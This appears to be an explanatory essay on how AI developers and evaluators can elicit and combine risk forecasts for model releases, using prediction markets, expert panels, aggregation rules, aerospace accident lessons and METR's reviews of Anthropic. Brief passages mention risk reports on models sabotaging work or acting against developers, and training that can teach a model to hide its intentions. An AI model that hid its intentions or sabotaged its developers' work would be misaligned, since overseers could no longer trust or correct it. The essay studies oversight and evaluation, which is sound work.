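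> If the company releases the model to all customers by April 15, 2027, with version 3 of its safeguards, will an outside panel confirm a serious incident within 90 days of release? A serious incident is an event anywhere in the world that causes at least one death or $10 million of damage and would probably not have happened without the model's help. Three panellists with no financial interest in the company examine reports from customers, journalists and the company's own monitoring, and two must agree to confirm an incident. The answer is "no" if they have confirmed nothing by midnight UTC on day 90. If the company misses the release date or weakens the safeguards before the panel confirms an incident, it cancels the question and refunds all trades.

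The question doesn't count harm that takes longer than 90 days to happen or to prove, such as harm from a weapon that someone spends a year building. A "no" also barely changes the estimated risk of a rare catastrophe. If the model has a steady 1% chance of causing one each year, the chance within 90 days is only about 0.25%. If the company withholds the model, nobody learns the answer, which affects incentives as described earlier.

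Making a contract conditional on release can produce a misleading price. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the final tests will reveal a serious flaw. A release would have a 20% chance of causing an incident if the flaw exists and 2% if it doesn't, and everyone expects the company to withhold a flawed model. Traders will price the contract at 2%, because they get their money back if the tests reveal the flaw. But releasing the model today, before the tests, would carry an 11% risk. An executive who skipped the tests because of the 2% price would be making a serious mistake. The company can reduce this problem by running the market after the tests, when traders have the same evidence as the people who decide.

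### Outside forecasters as a comparison group

A company can put the same questions to outsiders with no stake in the release. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, are good candidates. If staff give lower estimates than the outsiders, the staff may be distorting their answers or may know more.

Questions that don't affect the release help separate these explanations. Suppose staff and outsiders both average 30% on routine questions, such as whether a planned data centre will open on time, but staff give consistently lower probabilities than outsiders on questions that could delay a model. Staff's stake in the release then becomes a more likely explanation for the gap, although they may also have special knowledge about safety that they lack about data centres. Questions that resolve within weeks also show early on which group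 was more accurate.

Language models could make such comparisons cheaper. Abaluck found that the best models of 2025 and 2026 forecast about as well as the median public participant in a forecasting study, but still worse than superforecasters.

### Proposals and current use

Abaluck notes that several policies, including OpenAI's 2025 framework, already call for estimates of future risk. He wants regulators to require explicit conditional probabilities. Under his proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several forecasting models with read-only access to each developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the chance of specific disasters over one, three, six and twelve months if current plans continued. A high enough estimate would trigger a pause and a human audit, and work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen.

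Abaluck argues mainly that rules based on demonstrated abilities may act too late, after a model has become dangerous in a way nobody measured. His proposal also has forecasting models, rather than employees with shares, estimate the risk. But employees would still write the research notes used by those models, and a mandatory pause would give them a strong reason to leave out alarming results. Abaluck proposes civil and criminal penalties for deliberate concealment. He would also require the forecasting models to perform well against human forecasters before regulators relied on them, and he leaves the exact threshold for a pause to later work.

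One proposal is to add internal markets in which developers give employees money that they must use to trade. This would help with thin trading, but not with bias from a stake that all the traders share.

According to Schwarz, an Anthropic employee announced in 2024 that the company had launched an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". Schwarz also reports that Google's second market was still running in August 2024. It is unclear whether either company has used a market to decide on a release.

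Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 makes such a market harder to run. A price that implied a 40% chance of a delayed release could be valuable to investors, and every employee who saw it would know something the public didn't. Employees might also use what they know to bet on public prediction markets. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that in May, US authorities charged a Google engineer with fraud over bets that allegedly relied on confidential company data. Anthropic could limit a release market to a small group and bar its members from trading the company's shares while the market runs, but then fewer people could correct a false price.

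## Two-round expert protocols and the combining of estimates

A group too small to keep a market going can still produce useful estimates with a two-round protocol, in which people estimate privately, discuss the results, and then privately estimate again. The first round records what each person thought before hearing anyone else, which guards against the herding that led Ben to copy Ana. The discussion lets the one person who saw an alarming test tell the others. The company then combines the answers, and the formula it picks can determine whether one person's warning affects the release.

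### The IDEA protocol, step by step

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with decisions about biosecurity. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend a varied panel of about 10 to 20 people, although they cite evidence that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. At least two specialists, ideally from outside the panel, first check the questions for ambiguity.

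Panellists then investigate separately and may consult anyone except one another. For the probability of a single event, each person gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess. Starting with the extremes makes people consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number.

For a quantity, such as how many of 100 attempted break-ins a model will complete, panellists add a fourth figure: how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The organisers use it to put everyone's range on the same footing. If L, B and U are the lowest, best and highest values, C is the stated confidence and S is the common standard, then

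lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an evaluator expects 20 successes and is 60% confident that the number will fall between 10 and 40. Rescaled to 80% confidence, that range becomes about 7 to 47. Asking for an 80% range directly would be simpler, but the guide cites an experiment in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level.

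Next, the organisers show everyone's figures on a chart under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value that high or that low, but panellists don't have to agree. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA to score emerging issues, explains that the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, so that peer pressure would not distort judgements. After the discussion, panellists privately give their second estimates, and the organisers usually average these.

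Code names keep colleagues from knowing who gave which answer, but the organisers usually know, so the protocol is confidential and not anonymous. An employee who argues aloud for 30% during the discussion also reveals their estimate to everyone in the room. An AI developer could reduce this problem by having an outside facilitator read out the written reasons.

The guide allows two to six weeks for one panel, plus at least two weeks to prepare the questions. Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview for internal use six weeks before it published the system card. A developer on that schedule would need to prepare its questions before the model was ready for internal use.

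### Delphi, Sheffield and Cooke

IDEA modifies the Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), Delphi established the main principles of the field: repeated rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction. In a classic Delphi study, participants see one another's figures and written comments but don't talk. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that adding a single discussion makes the answers more accurate.

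The Sheffield framework also begins with private judgements, but the group then agrees on one probability distribution, meant to represent what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This gives leaders a single coherent answer, but it is a poor choice for a release decision because a senior manager or a majority who own company shares could steer the agreement, and the final result would not show that anyone had dissented.

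Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to the estimates of experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Experts first answer calibration questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert typically gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the truth lies below them. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall about once below the low value, once above the high value and 18 times between the two.

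| | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Chance that a calibrated expert would do this badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 62% |
| Expert B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | Less than 1 in 500,000 |

An expert's weight is the chance in the last column multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are. Expert B's ranges missed the true value 12 times out of 20, so B gets almost no weight, however narrow the ranges were.

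### How well the second round works

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of starfish. They randomly divided the participants into eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. Monitoring programmes later supplied the true values. In the table, the largest possible error on any question is 0.31.

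| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the median individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of the median group | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| True values inside the median group's 80% ranges | 69% | 77% |

In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well, and colleagues had not recommended any of the most accurate participants. A developer that asks only its most senior specialist therefore risks getting an inaccurate estimate.

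In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career psychologists, judged whether 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Their average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. After discussion, 254 individual estimates moved closer to the truth, 121 moved further away and 250 stayed the same. The average Brier error fell by 0.03, a modest improvement on first-round errors that ranged from 0.127 to 0.251. People who gave a wider variety of reasons were more accurate.

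Everyone in both studies took part in the discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question twice. In the reef study, the largest corrections usually came from people who had misunderstood a question. Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6 had the same problem, and a discussion among all 16 participants could have caught mistakes in the low answers as well as the high ones. But neither study tested forecasts of rare disasters or put participants in the position of an employee who loses $50,000 if the answer is high.

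### Should better forecasters count for more?

Weighting experts by performance makes sense only if some are consistently better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, call the opposite view the random expert hypothesis, which holds that differences in performance come from temporary disturbances and don't reflect anything lasting about the expert. They argue that anyone who ignores performance when combining answers assumes this hypothesis.

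Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) used 44 professional studies to test the hypothesis that experts differ in performance only by chance. For each study, they created 1,000 imaginary panels by shuffling the real answers among invented experts. If the hypothesis were true, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones, but the real experts' statistical accuracy was significantly better.

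Bolger and Rowe argued in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits, because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies when researchers scored both on the questions used to set the weights. That test favours performance weights, because they were chosen to fit those same questions. On questions held back from the weighting, the performance-weighted answers were statistically less accurate than the equally weighted ones, which gives Bolger and Rowe some support. Even when 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the performance-weighted score was only 75% of the equal-weight score. Supporters of performance weights reply that the weighted ranges are narrower, and so more useful to a decision maker.

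The two findings are compatible, because experts can differ in lasting ways even if a dozen questions are too few to measure the differences well. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgments*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018) wrote that there was still disagreement about the best way to elicit and combine judgements.

An AI developer has further reasons to be cautious about weighting staff by their answers to calibration questions. It could write questions about test scores that its evaluators haven't yet seen, but someone who predicts test scores well may know little about how a criminal would use the model. Because these questions would have no bearing on the release, an employee could also answer them all honestly, earn the highest weight on the panel, and then distort the estimate that does affect it. Equal weights are the safer starting point,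 though calibration questions can still show overconfident staff that their ranges are too narrow.

### Nine people say 1% and one says 30%

Suppose ten evaluators estimate the chance that a model will cause a serious accident. Nine say 1% and one says 30%. The mean is 3.9% and the median is 1%. A company could also convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back into a probability, which gives 1.45%. If the company delays any model with an estimated risk of 3% or more, it would delay this one if it used the mean and release it if it used either of the other methods.

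The best estimate depends on why the tenth person said 30%, so no formula can settle it. Perhaps all ten began at 1%, and only the tenth saw a test result that is 42 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. That evidence raises 1% to 30%, and would have done so for the other nine if they had seen it. The group's estimate should then be 30%, far above all three combined figures. But if the tenth person misread the question, the estimate should be 1%. Leaders who think these explanations equally likely should put the risk at about 15%. They would reach the mean of 3.9% only if they gave the outlier a one-in-ten chance of being right.

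The person's reasons usually help to distinguish the two cases. Somebody can check a claim that the model copied itself to another server, whereas "models are improving quickly" gives the other nine no new information. If the nine hear the specific evidence and still say 1%, they may have found a flaw in it, or they may have their own reasons to keep the figure low. Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends discussing outliers and removing only those that are clearly wrong, such as a probability above 100%.

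Some formulas automatically discount unusual opinions. Carvalho and Larson proposed one in which each expert repeatedly revises their estimate, giving more weight to opinions close to their own, until everybody agrees. In their example, experts who say 90%, 5% and 20% end up at 32%, whereas the mean is 38%. This helps if the 90% was a mistake, but it weakens the warning if the 90% was correct. They criticise an earlier formula for the opposite fault, in which a single distant opinion could greatly reduce the weight of an accurate majority.

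Averaging the ranges can also mislead leaders. If nine panelists give a range of 0.5% to 2% and the tenth gives 20% to 45%, the average range is about 2.5% to 6.3%, where nobody on the panel believes the true figure lies.

Leaders should therefore see every second-round estimate, with its range and written reasons, next to the combined figure. A panel of ten people who all say 3.9% has the same mean as the panel in the example, but the company should respond differently. The unanimous panel agrees that there is a moderate risk, which might justify extra safeguards. In the example, the company should find out what the one person with the high estimate saw. An outside facilitator may need to reword any reasons that would reveal who wrote them.

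### How the combining rule changes the answers

People who know how their estimates will be combined may change their answers to influence the result. Suppose nine evaluators believe the risk is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6%, which gives a mean of 3%. The evaluator who believes 5% has no financial stake but wants the group's figure to be right, which to them means 5%. If everyone else answers honestly, this evaluator can raise the mean to 5% by reporting 23%.

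Under the median, this evaluator gains nothing by exaggerating. The median is 3% whether they say 5%, 23% or 100%, and saying less than 3% could only move it further from what they believe. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that if each person has a preferred group figure and likes other figures less the further they lie from it on either side, nobody gains under the median by reporting a figure other than the one they prefer.

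But a person may prefer a figure other than the one they believe. An employee with shares may believe the risk is 5% but want the group to say 2%, and the median then gives them no reason to report anything other than 2%. Using the median prevents a minority from moving the result far, but the result will still be low if most of the panel wants a low figure.

The table compares the three rules for panels of ten.

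| Rule | Nine say 1%, one says 30% | Nine say 1%, one says 90% | Nine say 5%, one says 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.9% | 9.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Pooled odds | 1.45% | 1.95% | 2.2% |

When a risk is small, the mean is most vulnerable to overstatement and pooled odds to understatement. A single absurdly low answer more than halves the pooled result in the last column, and an answer of zero would make it zero. Since many staff would gain from a release, a company that pools odds needs to set a lowest permitted answer.

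The median's weakness is that the lone warning in the first column has no effect on it. A company can compensate by using the median as its headline figure but promising in advance to investigate the reasons behind any estimate above 10%. One exaggerated answer would then lead to a few days of testing but could not delay the model by itself. The company could also act on the third-highest estimate instead of the median, so that it would take three people to trigger a delay.

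Reputation affects the answers too. Carvalho and Larson cite work suggesting that experts protecting a reputation stay near the likely consensus, while those trying to build one overstate outcomes they think others will underrate. Keeping code names through the second round weakens both motives, as long as colleagues can't guess who is behind each name.

### Expert panels on AI risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi study of AI risks. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries began three rounds of questions, and 79% finished. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

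The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments added no new safeguards. Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, which fell to 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions. The 95% interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows only how precisely the study measured the average. Individual experts disagreed sharply. A panel in which a quarter say 70% and the rest say 5% would have almost the same average as one in which everyone says 21%.

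The estimates may also be too high. Some experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though part of the gap comes from their much stricter definition of catastrophe, 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They also write that the Delphi method exposes some of these disagreements without resolving them.

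*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which estimates were even further apart. A sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. Lohn suspects that this is partly because people mean different things by a probability, and recommends dividing each answer into evidence for the event, evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert who answers 25%, 75% and 0% and another who answers 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6% would both state a probability of 25%, because the evidence for the event is a quarter of all the evidence each of them has. But the second expert is saying that hardly anything is known, so leaders should respond by ordering more tests.

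Researchers have also used IDEA to estimate narrower risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a set-up in which each expert gives a written reason for every estimate. The organisers take the median of the first-round estimates to limit the effect of outliers, then focus the discussion on the questions with the most disagreement, so an unusual answer still gets attention.

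*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the protocol to AI-assisted cyberattacks. Its model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses has ten risk factors (one might be an attack's chance of success), and experts estimate each at five levels of AI ability. Each expert therefore gives 50 estimates, each with a range, a confidence level and a reason. Hemming and colleagues' guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, so fatigue may make the later answers worse unless the organisers spread the questions over several sessions.

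Finding enough experts is difficult because few people understand both AI development and a particular field of risk, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. The procedures are also expensive. Some participants wanted to find out whether language models could stand in for human experts, while others worried that the approach is new and lacks evidence. *Scalable Delphi*, which tests such simulated panels, cites an earlier study in which a model's ratings correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards. Ten simulated experts based on one model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

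### When the whole panel shares a bias

No protocol removes a bias that the whole panel shares. Suppose each evaluator's estimate is typically off by four percentage points for individual reasons, and is also three points too low because all the evaluators own shares. A single estimate then has a typical error of five points (the square root of 4² + 3²). Averaging ten estimates reduces the error to 3.3 points, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 3.0.

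Discussion may not help either, since no participant has a reason to challenge a mistake they all share. Wintle and colleagues mention a study in which experts forecast whether five findings in cancer research would replicate. The experts predicted success in 73% of their forecasts, but all five replications failed. Averaging those forecasts, however carefully, would still have produced a badly wrong estimate.

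The obvious remedy is to add outsiders with no stake in the release. How much they help depends on the rule for combining estimates. Suppose everyone believes the risk is 5%, but only the outsiders report 5% and staff report 2%.

| Panel of 11 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 staff, 5 outsiders | 3.4% | 2% |
| 5 staff, 6 outsiders | 3.6% | 5% |

Replacing one person barely changes the mean but raises the median from 2% to 5%, so whoever chooses the panel can choose the median. Adding outsiders dilutes the bias in the mean but doesn't remove it, and they may have biases of their own. A researcher known for warning about AI has a reputation to defend, and one who hopes for a contract with the developer may be as reluctant as its staff to give a high figure. Neither the reef study nor the replication study compared mixed panels with uniform ones, so they don't show how much mixing improves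 accuracy.

The company would learn more by reporting the staff's and outsiders' estimates separately. The two rounds then offer a partial test of why the groups differ. If staff start at 2% and outsiders at 8%, and both arrive at about 5% after sharing their evidence, they probably disagreed because they had seen different evidence. If they remain at 2% and 8%, the cause is more likely to be a stake in the release, or a difference in outlook like the one between Lohn's sceptical and concerned groups. It is harder to interpret a change by only one group. Outsiders who lower their estimate to 2% may have learned something reassuring, or may have deferred to people who know the model better. The facilitator should ask everyone who changes an estimate to write down which piece of evidence changed it.

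## Separating those who estimate from those who decide

The people who decide on a release may have chosen the panel that estimates its risk, may see only a summary of the panel's answers, and may settle how much risk is acceptable after they know the result. Each of these can bias the decision even if every evaluator is honest. For example, suppose the true risk is 10%, and a company commissions three unbiased assessments, each typically off by two percentage points. If the company relies on the lowest, its figure will average about 8.3%.

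The usual remedy is to have different people estimate the risk and decide on the release. In this arrangement, assessors don't depend on the managers who want the release, and their original estimates go to whoever decides. The company sets its decision rule beforehand, and nobody rewrites the assessors' summary without their consent. Aerospace accident investigators have documented what happens without these protections.

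### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after a rubber seal failed in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In an appendix to its report (1986), he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and that the higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He recorded a similar pattern in estimates of main engine failure.

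| Who gave the estimate | Chance of main-engine failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman offered two explanations, which match the two stages of reporting. Managers may have been assuring the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

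The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA by teleconference not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA's booster managers challenged this, and Thiokol asked for a private break, during which a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then agreed to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was safe to fly, but had ended up trying to prove that the boosters would not work.

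The commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. NASA's booster manager had also imposed a formal launch constraint in July 1985 because of O-ring damage, but then waived it for every later flight.

Forwarding the engineers' original advice would have let the final decision makers question them directly. But that might not have been enough, because the engineers' charts left out flights without O-ring damage. The commission later plotted every flight and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers alike had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, and that managers had not knowingly gambled with lives. Separating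 the people who estimate risk from those who decide does little to correct a mistake that both groups make.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to employees of the manufacturer. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA, but the company paid them and managed their careers. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated. Its final report (2020) cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding representatives said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

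The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which the flight-control software later involved in both crashes activated unexpectedly. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

The survey shows that these employees still depended on Boeing despite their formal duty to the regulator. It doesn't show how often pressure changed a safety finding, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each new representative individually and banned managers from interfering with the representatives' work. An expert panel that reported to the FAA in 2024 found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but left some,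 particularly through salaries and the ranking of staff for furloughs. An AI developer that moves its evaluators into a separate department would have the same problem if product executives still influenced the evaluators' pay.

### Formal dissent at NASA and the nuclear regulator

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the damage, but managers did not get them, and the shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing seven people. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003) found that the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as Lund had before Challenger.

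The board also criticised a slide that summarised the engineers' analysis for managers. Its title suggested that the test data were reassuring. Text near the bottom showed that the tests had used foam pieces of about 3 cubic inches, while the piece that hit Columbia was estimated at 1,920 cubic inches. A manager who read only the title would have missed this difference, which was the most important fact.

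NASA then gave its engineering, safety and medical specialists chains of command separate from the managers responsible for schedules and budgets. It also introduced a formal process for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or dissent. If they dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on and their own positions, and the next level of management decides. The dispute can go up to the head of NASA.

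In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because foam might break off again. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections in writing and did not appeal. The flight returned safely, but this is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since even a flight with a one-in-ten chance of disaster usually returns safely. Still, he knew who disagreed and why when he made the decision, unlike the officials who launched Challenger.

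The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two similar procedures. Employees can refuse to endorse a draft document and attach their reasons, or they can file a differing professional opinion against an established position. A three-person panel reviews the differing opinion, and managers choose one panellist from names the employee suggests. The employee can appeal the decision.

In 2013, Michael Peck, an NRC employee and former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used these procedures to argue that newly discovered earthquake faults meant the plant no longer met its licence. The agency rejected his opinion and his appeal in 2014. In 2016, seven NRC engineers worried about an electrical flaw in almost every US nuclear plant instead petitioned the agency as private citizens. The NRC's 2018 study of reprisals reported that some employees who had raised differing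 views believed they had suffered for it. A dissent procedure brings disagreement to leaders' attention, but it protects people less than an anonymous survey does because it identifies the dissenter.

### Reviewers and dissent inside AI companies

Anthropic has some internal separation between authors and reviewers. Its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the company's 2025 report on the risk that its models would sabotage work or act against their developers. Anthropic published that review alongside an outside one by METR (*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For its August 2026 Risk Report, it also published a review by Claude. thezvi mentions that Claude shared his concern that a company that knows what its tests measure may end up managing its models to suit them. Claude owns no shares in Anthropic, but its review is hardly independent because Anthropic trained it.

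According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not. METR reviewed part of the report under its own arrangement with Anthropic. An assessor appointed by the trust would have had less reason to worry about displeasing Anthropic's managers.

AI companies' policies also let staff report wrongdoing. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy (2025), Anthropic promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. OpenAI's 2025 framework refers employees to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline.

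These procedures are for breaches of policy. An employee who puts a risk at 10% when the official assessment implies 2% may have no breach to report. When METR asked in 2025 whether anyone had blown the whistle about the sabotage report, Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks. That could mean that nobody disagreed, that people were afraid to speak up, or that those who disagreed saw no non-compliance to report.

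A developer could adapt NASA's procedure with little effort. Any evaluator whose estimate is more than, say, three times the official figure could attach a page that managers are not allowed to edit, and the board would receive it before the release. Because the page would identify its author, the company should also offer an anonymous channel.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an attempt to compare Anthropic's answers with those of its staff. METR first asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only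 one person, who did not substantially contradict the company.

Written questions were more productive. Anthropic had first stated that training put only negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR's list of significant issues fell from six in an earlier draft to three. Without METR's questions, the report would probably have been more confident and less accurate.

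Anthropic's power over publication has changed between reviews.

| | Sabotage review, 2025 | Review of the Opus 4.6 research-risk assessment, spring 2026 | Research-speed assessment, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with staff | One private interview | Questions in a shared chat channel | About 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's power | Review before publication, understood to cover only secrets | General veto, plus redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
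| How Anthropic used it | No changes | No changes | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR explains that Anthropic never used its veto over METR's review, which criticised the company's staff survey. METR hopes to limit the company to redactions in future. Even an unused veto can make a reviewer more cautious, because the company could suppress a harsh review. METR reduced this risk by getting permission to say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if nothing appeared.

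In the autumn, Anthropic had less formal control over what METR published but used it much more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent more than eleven weeks examining how much AI had accelerated the company's research, and took no payment for it. METR could share its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

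His second reason is a real safety concern, since publishing a recipe for faster progress could increase the risk. But withholding the recipe leaves the public trusting METR's judgement much as it previously trusted Anthropic's. A regulator or second evaluator with access to the full evidence could check the work without publishing the recipe.

### Two versions of one estimate

METR's access also revealed the estimate behind Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the Risk Report was just below a factor of two. The company considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor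 of 1.97.

The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but omitted the company's own doubt and how close the estimate was to the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

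A company can prevent this kind of loss by requiring every summary to give the estimate, its range and its distance from the threshold. Writing "about 1.9, and possibly above 2" instead of "not yet 2" would have revealed no further trade secret except the number itself.

Brinsa also identifies McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who settles its risk assessments. As a co-founder, McCandlish knows the company well and has the authority to stop a release, but presumably also owns many of its shares. METR's findings don't show that this stake affected the August wording, but Anthropic could remove the doubt by giving the final say on risk summaries to someone without one.

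### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

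Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. (McCandlish described the research-speed assessment as separate from this arrangement, because it began earlier.)

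Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biology chapter of the August report, is in that tier. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares. But it pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Gujarat's auditors became more accurate after several changes, including being paid from a central pool instead of by the factories, but AI evaluation has no such pool.

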